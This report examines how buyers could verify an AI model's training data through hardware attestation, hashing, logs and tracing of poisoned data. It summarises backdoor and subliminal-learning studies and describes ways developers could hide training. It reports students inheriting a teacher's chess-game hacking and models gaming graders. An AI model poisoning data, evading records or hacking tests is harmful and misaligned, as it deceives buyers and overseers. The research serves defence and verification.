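2. The virtual machine and the GPU set up an encrypted connection, and the GPU supplies a signed report on its firmware and settings.
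3. The party requesting the run sends a fresh challenge, such as a random number, so that the developer cannot reuse an old record.
4. The training program loads the model's design, the settings and the tokeniser, and hashes each. It also hashes the manuals as it reads them, which produces the dataset hash.
5. The program trains the model and hashes the finished weights.
6. The program puts the challenge and all these hashes into a field that the processor leaves open for software. The processor adds the hash of the virtual machine, and a special Intel enclave signs the whole report.
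7. The verifier checks the signature and the challenge, compares the software hashes with published reference values, and compares the dataset hash with the one that the developer registered.

The processor signs whatever dataset hash the program supplies in step 6 without checking it, so the hash is only as reliable as the program that computed it.

Step 4 is hard for a large dataset, which does not fit in protected memory and so stays on an ordinary disk. If the program hashed the whole file before training on it, the host could swap a document after the hashing. Chantasantitam and colleagues therefore hash each record as the program reads it. But training programs read records in random order, so an ordinary chain of hashes would produce a different result each time.

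Their solution is to turn each record, together with its position in the dataset, into a large number and multiply the numbers modulo a 2,048-bit prime. The order of multiplication doesn't affect the result. For example, with the prime 11 and records that become 3, 5 and 7, the product is 105, which leaves a remainder of 6 in any order. Replacing the 5 with a 4 changes the remainder to 7. The result differs from an ordinary hash of the dataset, so to link the two, the system can compute both while reading the data once and sign the pair. A developer could use the same method to link the result to a Merkle root that it had already registered.

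The researchers trained GPT-2, with 124 million weights, on a collection of novels in about seven hours on one GPU. Hashing each record from disk made the run 5.6 per cent longer. They also fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion weights on about 52,000 examples, where the measurements added at most 2.3 per cent to the running time. Hashing should remain practical at larger scales. At 2.4 milliseconds per record, hashing the smaller Olmo 3 model's pre-training data, cut into blocks of 8,192 tokens, would take one processor core about 20 days.

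Attestation can detect extra documents that replaying only a sample of the training run can miss, because they would change the dataset hash even if the developer put them all in one batch. Rounding isn't a problem either, because the verifier doesn't need a second run to match the first. For fine-tuning, the signed report includes the hash of the starting model, so a verifier can follow the reports back through earlier stages if the developer attested to those too.

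### Checking the program

All of this assumes that the program trains only on what it hashes. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's system, points out that attestation proves which code the processor loaded, but not that the code is correct. A dishonest developer could write a program that hashes the 1,000 manuals and also trains on text hidden in its own files. The processor would still measure that program accurately and sign the report.

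The verifier therefore has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the measured image. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) recommends builds that anyone can reproduce exactly, with a hash for every component. It also warns about settings outside the measured image. Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's private AI service and found that unmeasured settings were an important source of weaknesses. For a training run, one such setting might be the address of a second dataset.

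Attestation certifies the program that ran, so the verifier still has to work out what that program did. A zero-knowledge proof of the whole run would leave less to inspect, because it certifies the training calculation itself.

### Two demonstrations

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with AI risks, and the start-up Mithril Security built AICert, an early version of this idea based on a TPM (Aguirre and Millet, 2024, *Verifiable Training of AI Models*). The TPM measures the software as the machine starts, then binds the training settings and data to the finished weights in a signed certificate. Anyone who has the data can hash it and compare the result with the certificate.

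AICert works only for fine-tuning on public data, using machines rented in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Aguirre and Millet do not give the size of any model they trained. They acknowledge that no outsider has audited the system and that its robustness is untested. AICert relies on a virtual TPM, which the cloud company provides in software, so a verifier has to trust Microsoft as well. The team planned to add Azure's confidential GPUs next.

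They also overpromise. They write that a verifier can confirm that the fine-tuning did not introduce any backdoors, but the certificate supports only claims about which data was used, not about what that data contains. They later concede that the project has yet to address poisoned datasets.

The second demonstration covers more of a model's lifecycle. Morrison presented software from EQTY Lab in *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, a talk for the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI. Morrison had recently joined EQTY Lab after 17 years in the US government, and recalled that companies still sent health regulators their test results as PDFs, some made from screenshots.

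EQTY Lab applied its software to MindEye 2, a model that reconstructs images from brain scans. The software produced linked certificates for training, tuning, benchmark tests and use. These recorded the data and code that went into each stage and where it ran, which was on Intel and NVIDIA chips in North Carolina. An auditor could confirm the benchmark results without repeating the work or seeing the underlying data. Morrison put the computing overhead at 10 per cent, which is the company's own figure, and did not give the model's size.

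Both projects showed that the components work together, but neither reported testing whether a skilled developer could obtain a false certificate, which is the test that matters most to a defence buyer.

### What confidential training costs in 2026

Attestation that covers the GPU requires its confidential mode, which slows training. Two companies that sell confidential computing measured the slowdown in June 2026, each on machines with eight GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the time per training step with the mode on and off. *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) reports lost throughput during fine-tuning, which the table converts to extra time.

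| Training run | GPUs | Extra time | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts model, about 43 billion weights | 8 B200 | 11% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Ordinary model, 41 billion weights | 8 B200 | 13% | Asad and Grunseid |
| The same model with 8-bit numbers | 8 B200 | 24% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Gemma 4 31B, all weights | 8 H200 | 22% | Verma and Drean |
| Gemma 4 31B, LoRA | 8 H200 | 48% | Verma and Drean |
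| Llama 3.3 70B, all weights | 8 B300 | 27% | Verma and Drean |
| Llama 3.3 70B, LoRA | 8 B300 | 42% | Verma and Drean |

These companies have no obvious reason to exaggerate the slowdown. NVIDIA advertises up to 98 per cent of normal performance, but it tested models answering requests, not training, and its own results show throughput losses of 1 to 7.5 per cent.

The GPU calculates at full speed in confidential mode, but passing data or commands between chips takes longer. LoRA slows down more because each step involves less calculation but nearly as much coordination. Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole training slowdown to encrypted traffic between GPUs. Verma and Drean found nearly the same delay per exchange on the older Hopper chips, which don't encrypt those links, so they suspect a fixed set-up delay in NVIDIA's firmware. Outsiders cannot easily settle the question because the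 firmware is closed.

Scale is a bigger obstacle than speed. NVIDIA supports confidential computing on up to eight connected Blackwell GPUs and offers an eight-GPU protected mode on Hopper. OPEN-1B, with only 1.6 billion weights, needed 48 GPUs. In large runs, GPUs in different machines normally exchange data directly, but Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks this. The data must instead pass through each machine's main processor, and they did not measure how much time that adds.

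Newer hardware should help. VentureBeat reports that NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs, encrypts every connection inside the rack. A new standard for connecting devices securely could remove the detour between machines, but the hardware and drivers that Asad and Grunseid tested did not yet support it. The attestation software also has to be extended to cover training across several machines. Chantasantitam and colleagues suggest that each machine could sign for its share of the data and a verifier could combine the hashes, but they leave the problem of a corrupted machine to future work.

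### Whom the verifier has to trust

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) observes that attestation "moves the trust question rather than dissolving it". Much of the trust moves to the chip maker. Gloria Z explains that anyone who can certify keys in the manufacturer's name could sign a report for a run that never took place, without owning a chip. The verifier must also assume that nobody altered the chip's design or tampered with the chip between the factory and the data centre.

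Firmware flaws are a particular problem for records that must stay trustworthy for years. When researchers find a flaw in a chip's firmware, Gloria Z advises treating every system on the old version as insecure. A company running a chat service can install the update and keep operating, but a developer that finished training two years earlier would have to repeat the run to get a report signed by the updated firmware. The signatures may also become less trustworthy over time, because AMD's system signs its reports with elliptic-curve cryptography, which the NSA called into question in its December warning. Entering the report in a public log on the day of the run would at least show that the report existed before anyone knew of the flaw.

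*TEE Anchor* (2026) reports that researchers have also extracted secrets from enclaves by physical means, including in attacks disclosed in 2025. The designers say they never promised to stop such attacks. AMD's security model assumes that whoever houses the machine will not attack the hardware, according to the primer, which takes the recent attacks as confirmation that this assumption is necessary. Allen and colleagues explain that chip makers gave up some resistance to physical attack in exchange for speed and larger protected memory, and now rely on cloud companies to guard the machines.

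That division of labour suits a hospital that rents a guarded server and wants to keep its data from other customers. It suits a training record less well, because the developer is the party under suspicion and, if it trains in its own data centre, also controls physical access to the servers. A buyer can reduce this risk by requiring the developer to train in an independent company's cloud, though the developer and the cloud company could still collude.

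### Comparison with replay and zero-knowledge proofs

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) judge in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that security features built into AI chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of the methods they compare. But they also see severe security problems, such as untrusted suppliers. The table compares attestation with the other two ways of proving use.

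| | Sampled replay | Zero-knowledge proof | Trusted hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Repeating the sampled steps, and 13 to 77% longer steps in tests of exactly repeatable fine-tuning | About 250 seconds per fine-tuning step for a model with 13 billion weights | 11 to 48% more training time, plus up to about 6% for hashing data |
| Secrecy | Verifier usually sees the sampled data and weights | Data and weights stay hidden | Data and weights stay hidden, but the verifier must inspect the program |
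| Trust assumptions | Verifier's own computers, and a sample that includes a false step | The mathematics, and a correct description of the training | Chip maker, firmware, supply chain, host and training program |
| Readiness | Tested on fine-tuning up to 14 billion weights and pre-training at 1.6 billion | Tested on fine-tuning up to 13 billion weights; a design for the largest runs is about three years from a proof of concept | Confidential GPUs on sale; attested training tested on one GPU with up to 8 billion weights |

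Trusted hardware is clearly closer to commercial readiness than zero-knowledge proofs. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined four vendors and found that none sold zero-knowledge proofs of a model's answers, even though answers are far easier to prove than training.

### How soon a buyer could use it

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect purpose-built verification chips to take six to ten years, but other forecasts are shorter. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that it would take one to three years to add a secure processor in a tamper-proof enclosure to existing machines, and two to five to make new chips and replace enough of the old ones. But it warns that a fast processor that both sides trust may be difficult to design. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* is more pessimistic. It notes that nuclear arms control researchers spent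 three decades trying to build electronics that rivals could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

These delays mostly affect rival states. An American air force buying from an American contractor doesn't need a new chip. It already depends on Intel and NVIDIA for much of its computing, so trusting their keys adds little new risk. Gloria Z argues that companies such as Apple and Google also have commercial reasons to fix the technology's problems, because they already use confidential virtual machines to offer private AI services. Those services run finished models, but a fine-tuning job can use much of the same equipment.

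The air force could start with a contract for one fine-tuned model. The contractor would register the root of the 1,000 manuals, publish the training program's source code, run the job on a single eight-GPU machine in an independent cloud, and enter the signed report in a public log. Chantasantitam and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion weights in under four and a half hours on one GPU, so even a 48 per cent delay would add only about two hours. If the program and the hardware were sound, the report would account for everything the program added to the starting model, but not for the starting model's training.

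## Hidden data and poisoned data: what a valid record leaves unproved

The air force's record leaves out the starting model's earlier training and any further training the contractor might do after the job ends. Even a record that covered both could be accurate while the manuals used for training were poisoned.

### Training outside the recorded run

The simplest way to hide training data is to train on it before the recorded run and present the resulting model as the starting point. Choi and colleagues' seed prevents this for models trained from scratch, because an already trained model would not match the starting weights that the seed produces. The developer still chooses the 32-bit number that goes into the seed, so it can pick from about 4.3 billion pairs of starting weights and data order. A verifier can remove that choice by picking the number after the developer has committed to the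 dataset.

The seed fixes only the beginning of the run. A developer could train honestly for a while and then switch to weights from a second run that used undeclared data. Choi and colleagues simulated this with GPT-2, switching after the ninth checkpoint. The weights changed abruptly at the switch. A model also normally shows slight memorization of text from several intervals back, but after the switch this one showed none for text from before it.

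They then simulated an attempt to disguise such a jump with invented checkpoints, each a weighted average of the weights before and after it. The model's general performance seemed to improve smoothly, but the invented checkpoints showed no recent memorization of the data they had supposedly been trained on. A developer could create that memorization by briefly training each checkpoint on the declared data, but this would change the weights again, perhaps enough for the verifier to notice.

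Small additions in the middle of a run are harder to find. The developer could add hidden documents to one interval and leave out the same number of declared ones, so that the weights move a normal distance. It could also secretly lower the learning rate for that interval. The memorisation test can expose the missing documents if there are enough of them, but Choi and colleagues did not test secretly lowering the learning rate.

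A seed does not help with fine-tuning, because the starting weights come from an earlier model. DeepSeek has not released R1's training data, so the records for a product built on R1 would cover the fine-tuning but not the training of R1 itself.

Training after the recorded run is easier to detect if the buyer receives the weights. The proof should include a hash of the finished weights, because even one further training step would change it. Some harmless changes also alter the hash. For example, developers often round a model's weights to fewer bits to reduce the computing resources needed to run it. They need to log that conversion so that the buyer can repeat it.

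A customer who uses the model over the internet never receives the weights. Banerjee and Aarne suggest periodic checks that the model in service matches a reference hash, ideally through a hardware-enforced channel. They also want several people to approve each new deployment. A hosted model also receives a system prompt, standing instructions that the provider adds to every conversation. An attacker could put a backdoor's trigger in the system prompt without changing the weights, so the check needs to cover the prompt too.

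### Data that another model wrote

A developer can also bring in undeclared data indirectly. Suppose the helicopter developer trains a private model on a competitor's stolen manuals, has it write 50,000 questions and answers, and trains the product on those. The product's record is complete, since it lists all 50,000. An exclusion query for passages from the stolen manuals would probably find no match, because the private model reworded the material. The stated origin is also true in a narrow sense, since the files came from the developer's own server.

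*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* described a version of this problem in 2023. It proposed a public trust that would control access to human-written training data and check that developers used nothing else. But synthetic text already seemed able to provide a significant part of the benefit of human text in pre-training, which would let developers do without the trust.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording which model generated each synthetic sample. A useful entry would contain the hash of the generating model's weights, the full prompt and the random seed. A verifier could then regenerate a few hundred samples and compare them, allowing for rounding differences. If the generator is another company's closed model, the developer can log only its name and the date. In both cases, the text's origin is only partly documented without the generator's own training record.

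### Traits that pass through harmless text

Reading the generated text is not a reliable substitute for that record. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seems unrelated to it. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic experiment. Researchers give a "teacher" model a system prompt saying it loves owls, then ask it to continue short lists of numbers. They discard any answer that contains more than numbers and fine-tune a "student", which starts from the same base model, on the rest. The student never sees the system prompt, but it often names the owl when asked for its favourite animal.

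A developer could log all of those lists with valid hashes and signatures, and a reader would find only numbers. The log also needs to include the teacher's system prompt, because the cause lies there.

In early experiments, Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but for only a few animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. The effect also seemed to require that the teacher and student share a base model.

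In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (June 2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues argued that the effect was fragile. It appeared when they trained LoRA adapters (small sets of added weights) of moderate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended heavily on the system prompt. One student model was trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured wolves, under a prompt that called the student ChatGPT. It named the wolf in 97.9 per cent of its answers under that prompt, but in only 0.9 per cent when the prompt called it Qwen. This fragility should not reassure a buyer, because a tester who used the wrong prompt could miss the trait.

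Feng and colleagues corrected the main claim in November. Nief and colleagues had used one learning rate for LoRA additions of every size, which put the smallest at a disadvantage. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each size, the smallest additions picked up the trait most strongly. After about 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest addition named the cat 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a student with all its weights trained. But with 500,000 lists, full training also transferred the trait strongly. Repeating a small dataset many times did not have the same effect as adding new lists. An auditor therefore can't declare a synthetic dataset safe without knowing how the developer will use it and in what quantity.

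Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, showed that more serious behaviour than a fondness for cats can pass in the same way. They trained teacher models to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name, and in English otherwise. They then trained student models on about 90,000 of the teachers' number lists, which contained neither women's names nor French. The students answered in French for 23.5 per cent of prompts with women's names and for none of the others.

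In another experiment, they steered a teacher to cheat at a computer chess game that it could win only by hacking. Students trained on its number lists tried to hack in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model. Students trained on lists from ordinary or randomly altered teachers hacked no more often than the original.

These results show that such transfer is possible, but Dubiński and colleagues do not claim to know how often it happens in commercial training. The backdoor was much weaker in the students than in their teachers, which answered in French 95.5 per cent of the time. In the main experiments, the students also learned from the teacher's probabilities for up to 32 possible next tokens, which convey more information than the lists of numbers alone. Without those probabilities, transferring the backdoor took 4.5 million lists, and it reached 17 per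 cent at best. Some developers train on another model's probabilities, and a record of that training would have to hash the probabilities along with the text.

Transfer still mostly requires a shared base model. When Dubiński and colleagues used a Qwen model's answers to train a model from NVIDIA's Nemotron family, a skill that had passed between Qwen models did not transfer, but Feng and colleagues found weak transfer between different base models. A developer can lower the risk by generating synthetic data with a model unrelated to the one being trained, and a buyer can check this if the log identifies the generator.

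Detection may also improve. Banerjee and Aarne knew of no technique for finding subliminal learning, Phantom Transfer or inductive backdoors in training data. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) has since presented a tool for detecting subliminal learning, but warns that better understanding could also lead to stronger attacks. Later studies of Phantom Transfer, cited by Feng and colleagues, found faint traces of the hidden preference in its poisoned data. People and language models can often spot these traces by reading the data, so the attack may be easier to detect than it first appeared.

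### A valid proof of training on poisoned data

If one of the 1,000 manuals is poisoned, a verifier who replays the training will still get matching weights. A zero-knowledge proof would also succeed, and it would keep the buyer from reading the manuals. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* stated in 2020 that its method guarantees which data the developer used, but that someone still has to check that data for manipulation.

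Pre-training datasets are too large for anyone to find poisoned documents by reading them. In the experiment by Souly and colleagues, 250 of 15 billion documents were poisoned, or one in 60 million. At that rate, a random sample of one million documents has about a 1.7 per cent chance of including at least one poisoned document (1 − (1 − 1/60,000,000)^1,000,000).

| Documents sampled at random | Chance of including a poisoned one |
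|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.7% |
| 10 million | 15% |
| 42 million | 50% |
| 276 million | 99% |

A person reading one document a minute would get through about 120,000 in a full working year, so reading the sample of one million would take more than eight years. The reader would also have to recognise the poisoned document, and up to 249 other poisoned documents would remain.

A classifier can score the whole collection. If it catches 99 per cent of poisoned documents, it will leave two or three of the 250, far too few for the attack that Souly and colleagues tested. To get 250 past it, an attacker would have to plant 25,000, or 250,000 if it catches 99.9 per cent. In a similar calculation for a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, Banerjee and Aarne find that the attacker would still need to supply only 0.00029 per cent of the data. They conclude that even extraordinarily accurate filters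 let too much through. But by their figures, such a filter makes the attacker produce a thousand times as much text, and that much repetitive material might be easier to notice.

A more serious weakness is that the calculation gives each poisoned document the same independent chance of escaping the filter. An attacker who knows how the filter works can write 250 documents that all escape it. This is why Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep their filters secret and divide the work so that few employees understand the whole system.

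False alarms limit how strict the filter can be. If it wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of clean documents, it will flag 15 million of them, or about 60,000 for every poisoned one it catches. Checking all 15 million by hand would take one reader 125 years. The developer would have to discard them all unread, and useful material that resembles an attack, such as articles about computer security, would probably be discarded most often.

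Some poisoned data also resembles ordinary data too closely for existing filters to catch. In *Beware What You Autocomplete*, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) tested four defences on code datasets containing planted vulnerabilities. A standard code scanner missed the disguised vulnerabilities, a language model did poorly at detecting them, and two methods of grouping similar files could not separate the poisoned files from the clean ones.

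A developer can check that its filter works by planting documents it should catch, a method that Banerjee and Aarne call canary testing. If the filter catches all of 1,000 planted documents, its miss rate for that kind of document is probably below 0.3 per cent. The test would also reveal whether an employee had secretly replaced the filter with a weaker one. It does not measure how well the filter catches attacks that the tester has not thought of.

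### Tracing a bad output to its source

Records become more useful once a model misbehaves, because an investigator then knows what to look for. Banerjee and Aarne consider finding the training samples behind a known bad behaviour one of the most important open problems in data auditing, and more manageable than filtering for every possible attack.

Gao and colleagues made considerable progress on this in July 2026 with a system called CodeTracer, which starts from a single malicious suggestion by a model that completes programmers' code:

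1. A language model describes what makes the suggestion dangerous and picks out the malicious code.
2. A second program compares that code with every function in the fine-tuning data and selects the 500 most similar files.
3. The language model reads each of the 500 and decides whether it contains the same dangerous behaviour.

In most of the tests, the researchers hid 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones. CodeTracer missed at most 3 per cent of the poisoned files on average, while the ten rival methods usually missed more than half. Each search took about 47 seconds and cost 33 cents. With the traced files removed, the attack succeeded no more than 3 per cent of the time. CodeTracer also worked when there were 8 million clean files, and when attackers padded their code or added comments to mislead the language model.

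In one test it wrongly flagged 40 files, twice the number of poisoned files in the collection. Deleting 40 files out of 80,000 does little harm, but an investigator should not name a culprit on this evidence alone. Someone could also invent a malicious suggestion to get another person's files blamed, so Gao and colleagues recommend that a person review each report. If the developer has kept the exact weights that were in service, the reviewer can also test whether the model produces the reported output.

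CodeTracer needs the fine-tuning data, so if an insider who had planted 20 files deleted them before the investigation began, the search would find nothing. If the developer registered a Merkle root of the data before training, the investigator can check that the collection is still complete. If the developer has lost the data, the root can only show whether a copy found elsewhere matches the registered data.

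The method depends on the poisoned files resembling the bad output. It would probably fail on a backdoor introduced through number lists, because they look nothing like an answer in French. An investigator could still use the log to find which model wrote the lists, test that model for the same behaviour, and identify every other model trained on its output. Gao and colleagues also assume that the starting model is clean. A pre-training collection of 15 billion documents has about 2,000 times as many files as their largest test.

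Once the investigator has found the poisoned data, the developer has to remove its effects. The log records when the program used each document, so the developer can return to the last checkpoint before the first poisoned one and retrain from there. For a short fine-tuning run, this may take only hours. In pre-training, where the program shuffles the data, starting from a checkpoint saves very little. If 250 poisoned documents lie at random positions in a run of 1.4 million steps, the first will appear after about 5,600 steps on average, and the developer will have to repeat more than 99 per cent of the run.

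Finding who planted the data is harder than finding the data. If the data came from inside the company, the log shows which employee's key signed it, though someone may have stolen the key. If it came from the web, the log shows an address and a date. Gao and colleagues consider an attacker who puts poisoned code in public repositories and makes them look popular. The address of such a repository might lead only to an abandoned account, but other developers can still search their own logs for files from that account.

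## Why large developers struggle to produce a full record

An investigator can trace a poisoned file only if the developer logged it when it arrived. Developers collected much of the data behind today's models before anyone asked them for hashes, and newer models often build on older ones. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, OpenAI used the same base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series. If so, a log that OpenAI started with GPT-5 would contain none of the base model's pre-training data.

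### Missing history

A developer can still hash whatever old files it has kept, but a hash made today shows only that the file exists today, not that a training program read it three years ago. Downloading the sources again doesn't help much either. When Carlini and colleagues downloaded a 2018 image dataset in 2023, only about a third of the original files were still online and unchanged.

Some sources are no longer officially available. Developers trained several well-known language models on Books3, a collection of 196,640 books from a pirate library, before a Danish rights group forced its withdrawal in 2023. A verifier now has no official copy to compare with a developer's.

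Audits of published datasets give some idea of how much of the data's history is missing. Most of these audits look at licences, which state what the owner allows others to do with the data. Assigning the right licence requires knowing where the data came from, so a missing or wrong licence is a rough sign that the data's origin was poorly recorded.

In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023) examined 1,858 fine-tuning datasets. The sites hosting them stated no licence for 72 per cent, a share the team cut to 30 per cent by going back to the original papers and repositories. Of the Hugging Face licences that the team checked, 66 per cent were in a different category from the one the dataset's author had chosen, often a more permissive one. Such research can recover some missing licence information, but it can't establish which version of the data a developer used.

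A dataset's licence may also conflict with the terms of its sources. *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024), a later audit, records those terms separately, including OpenAI's restrictions on using its models' output to build competitors.

The newest figures on licence records are no better. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, found that 96.5 per cent of datasets with a permissive label lacked the full licence text. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same team, traced 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset to a model to an application, and found that 62.3 per cent passed through at least one item with no declared licence. In one case, 1,656 applications use a model with a permissive licence, but nine of the model's 21 declared training datasets have no licence.

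The 62.3 per cent may be somewhat too high, because the researchers counted vague labels such as "other" as missing. It also covers only models whose publishers list their training datasets in a standard field on Hugging Face, and just 7.1 per cent do. One tenth of the unlicensed datasets, at most 312, accounted for 89.5 per cent of the cases in which a model acquired a licence that its data lacked. The curators of those datasets could therefore repair a large part of the record.

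### Data from many hands

A developer that starts a new model today can log everything from the first day. But it still depends on outside suppliers for much of its post-training data, and each supplier needs its own record.

OpenAI relies on contractors to write and rate answers, with more than ten thousand on some projects, according to Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. The rules forbid contractors to use AI, but some do, and their employers have fired several for it. Reviewers are told not to use detection software because it is unreliable, so they look for repetitive wording, heavy use of dashes and suspiciously fast work. A developer could therefore, in good faith, record machine-written text as human work.

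Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst answer on purpose to sabotage the training. The contractor doubted that this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were rating too. If each rater signed their ratings with their own key, the developer could later find and remove one person's work, but could not tell from the signatures whether that person had rated honestly.

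Licensed archives are easier to sign, because the publisher can hash the whole archive and sign it once. The licence may still prevent the developer from showing the text to a verifier. Conversations with users are harder to sign, because users have no reason to sign them and only the developer can attest to where the data came from. The developer may also have to erase a conversation later. OpenAI's contractors, for example, read and rate real ChatGPT conversations, some of which include personal information.

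Reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated workplaces that models practise in, come from another set of suppliers. Each environment includes tasks and a grader, a program that scores the model's attempts. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the business for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, and found that specialised start-ups, older data suppliers such as Mercor, software companies and the labs' own teams all build environments. One lab may buy from many sellers. Anthropic, for example, has tried many start-ups, according to Palazzolo in *The Enigma of the Data Labeling Startup Explosion*.

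A seller can hash and sign the environment it delivers, but often doesn't know how the lab uses it. One founder told Barber and Denain that it would be hard to say how much customers used the product for reinforcement learning and how much they used it to generate worked examples. Only the lab can continue the record after delivery. Banerjee and Aarne want suppliers to provide auditable records of who has handled their data, but say the methods still need research.

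### Data that does not exist before training

In reinforcement learning, the model may attempt the same task 64 or 128 times. Its scored attempts are the training data, so the developer cannot commit to that data before the run.

The list of tasks also changes. A model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always solves, and one person Barber and Denain interviewed suggested dropping a task once the model solves it about 70 per cent of the time. Builders also keep revising their graders, because models find ways to score well without doing the task. In a coding exercise, for example, a model may look up the later version of the code that contains the answer.

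The developer can commit in advance to the starting weights, the first set of tasks and graders, and the rule for dropping tasks. During the run, it can log each revised grader and hash each batch of attempts before the model learns from them. A verifier can later rerun the graders on a sample of attempts, which takes far less computation than training. This would expose false scores, but the verifier would have to regenerate an attempt to notice that an insider had written it by hand and passed it off as the model's.

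Storing the attempts takes little space. If a developer uses 100,000 tasks with 64 attempts each, and an attempt averages 10,000 tokens, the total is 64 billion tokens, or 256 gigabytes at four bytes per token. Storing the model's state throughout training is much harder. Banerjee and Aarne suggest keeping a snapshot of the weights, the optimiser state and the batch of data at every training step. For the smaller Olmo 3 model's pre-training, the weights and optimiser state alone would take about 118 petabytes, which they acknowledge would be a major bottleneck. In practice, a developer would hash every step and keep full copies only at intervals.

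### Trade secrets and copyright suits

Developers also have reasons to record less than they could. A detailed record describes how to build the model, and a rival could learn from a list of purchased tasks what the next model is supposed to do. Labs appear willing to pay to keep such information private. Two founders told Barber and Denain that an exclusive environment costs four to five times as much as one that the seller may also offer to others. Labs also build some environments themselves, partly to keep their priorities confidential. A detailed record could be a security risk too, because an attacker who knew a developer's exact sources and filters could aim poisoned documents at them.

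Copyright also gives developers a self-interested reason not to produce a full record. In 2023, Mahari and colleagues listed growing legal scrutiny and the effort of tracing so many sources among the causes of poor documentation. The legal risk has since grown. In Bartz v. Anthropic, a US federal court accepted fair use as a defence for training on books, but not for obtaining and storing pirated copies. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, and the settlement was approved in July 2026, according to Jewitt and colleagues.

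The claim depended on where the books came from, which is the information a provenance record contains. The ruling also gives a developer that finds pirated books in its archive a good legal reason to delete them, but a verifier needs the files to check anything beyond the root.

Supporters of cryptographic records reply that a developer can prove facts about its training data while keeping the data secret. The developer can publish a commitment, which reveals nothing about the data, and then prove selected facts in zero knowledge. This is a good way to keep the data from competitors, apart from the computation the proofs require.

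In American civil cases, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. Publishing only a hash of the training data does not exempt the data itself from discovery, though a judge can restrict who sees it, for example to lawyers and expert witnesses. The hash also helps the other side, whose experts can use it to check that they received the same files the developer committed to. A developer that deletes the files once a lawsuit is foreseeable can be penalized for doing so.

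A zero-knowledge proof might still narrow the dispute. The developer could prove that none of a publisher's articles appear in the committed data, and offer that proof instead of the data. The publisher would object that the proof doesn't cover reworded copies or data outside the commitment, and the judge could order disclosure anyway. Cryptography therefore does very little for developers worried about liability, although it helps a lot with concerns about imitation.

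Regulators fall somewhere in between. The EU's AI Office can already request a developer's technical file. A regulator that can also inspect the data in confidence could check it against the published root to confirm that the developer had not prepared a cleaner set for the visit. The public and the developer's rivals would still see only the root. Zero-knowledge proofs alone would not satisfy such a regulator, because they work only for questions that somebody has already turned into a calculation. After an unexpected failure, investigators need to read the data and follow up on whatever they find. The developer has to trust the regulator to prevent leaks, and may worry that a court could obtain the file from the regulator.

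Developers will have an incentive to keep poor records as long as a detailed record can expose them to lawsuits and a missing one carries no penalty. A buyer or legislature could change this by treating an unexplained gap in the record as the developer's failure.

### What developers disclose

Public disclosure has been getting worse. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 points of disclosure, 20 of which concern how developers acquire and process data and what it contains. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41. Part of the fall comes from stricter questions and new companies on the list, but some companies also stopped publishing information they had published before.

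Training data was among the topics the companies disclosed least about. The questions required less detail than a cryptographic record would. For example, companies had to name their five largest sources each of licensed and synthetic data. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test questions.

Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, reports that Meta released no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google was significantly late with the documentation for Gemini 2.5. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report for Stanford CRFM's transparency index also fell, from 74 per cent in 2024 to 30 per cent in 2025, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

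A developer can publish a model's weights without publishing its training data. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, although both release open-weight models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that models with available training data accounted for 79.3 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face in 2022 but only 39 per cent in 2025. The earlier models were mostly small ones for classifying and searching text and images, so the fall also reflects a change in what people download.

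IBM's score of 95 shows that a large company can disclose far more than its competitors do. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses earned about five times as many points as the others for disclosing the data, computing and other resources behind their models. This may be because business customers ask more questions, which would be encouraging for a government buyer. Still, the index measures what companies say about their data, so a company could earn a high score with false answers.

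### An agency asks for provenance

Suppose a customs agency wants a model that summarises shipping documents. A supplier offers one that it fine-tuned from an open-weight model, and the agency follows Sherman's advice to know its supplier. It can reasonably ask for the following now:

- The name and version of the starting model, with a hash of its weights. The agency can download the same release and compare.
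- Confidential access to the fine-tuning data, with its Merkle root and the date on which the supplier registered it.
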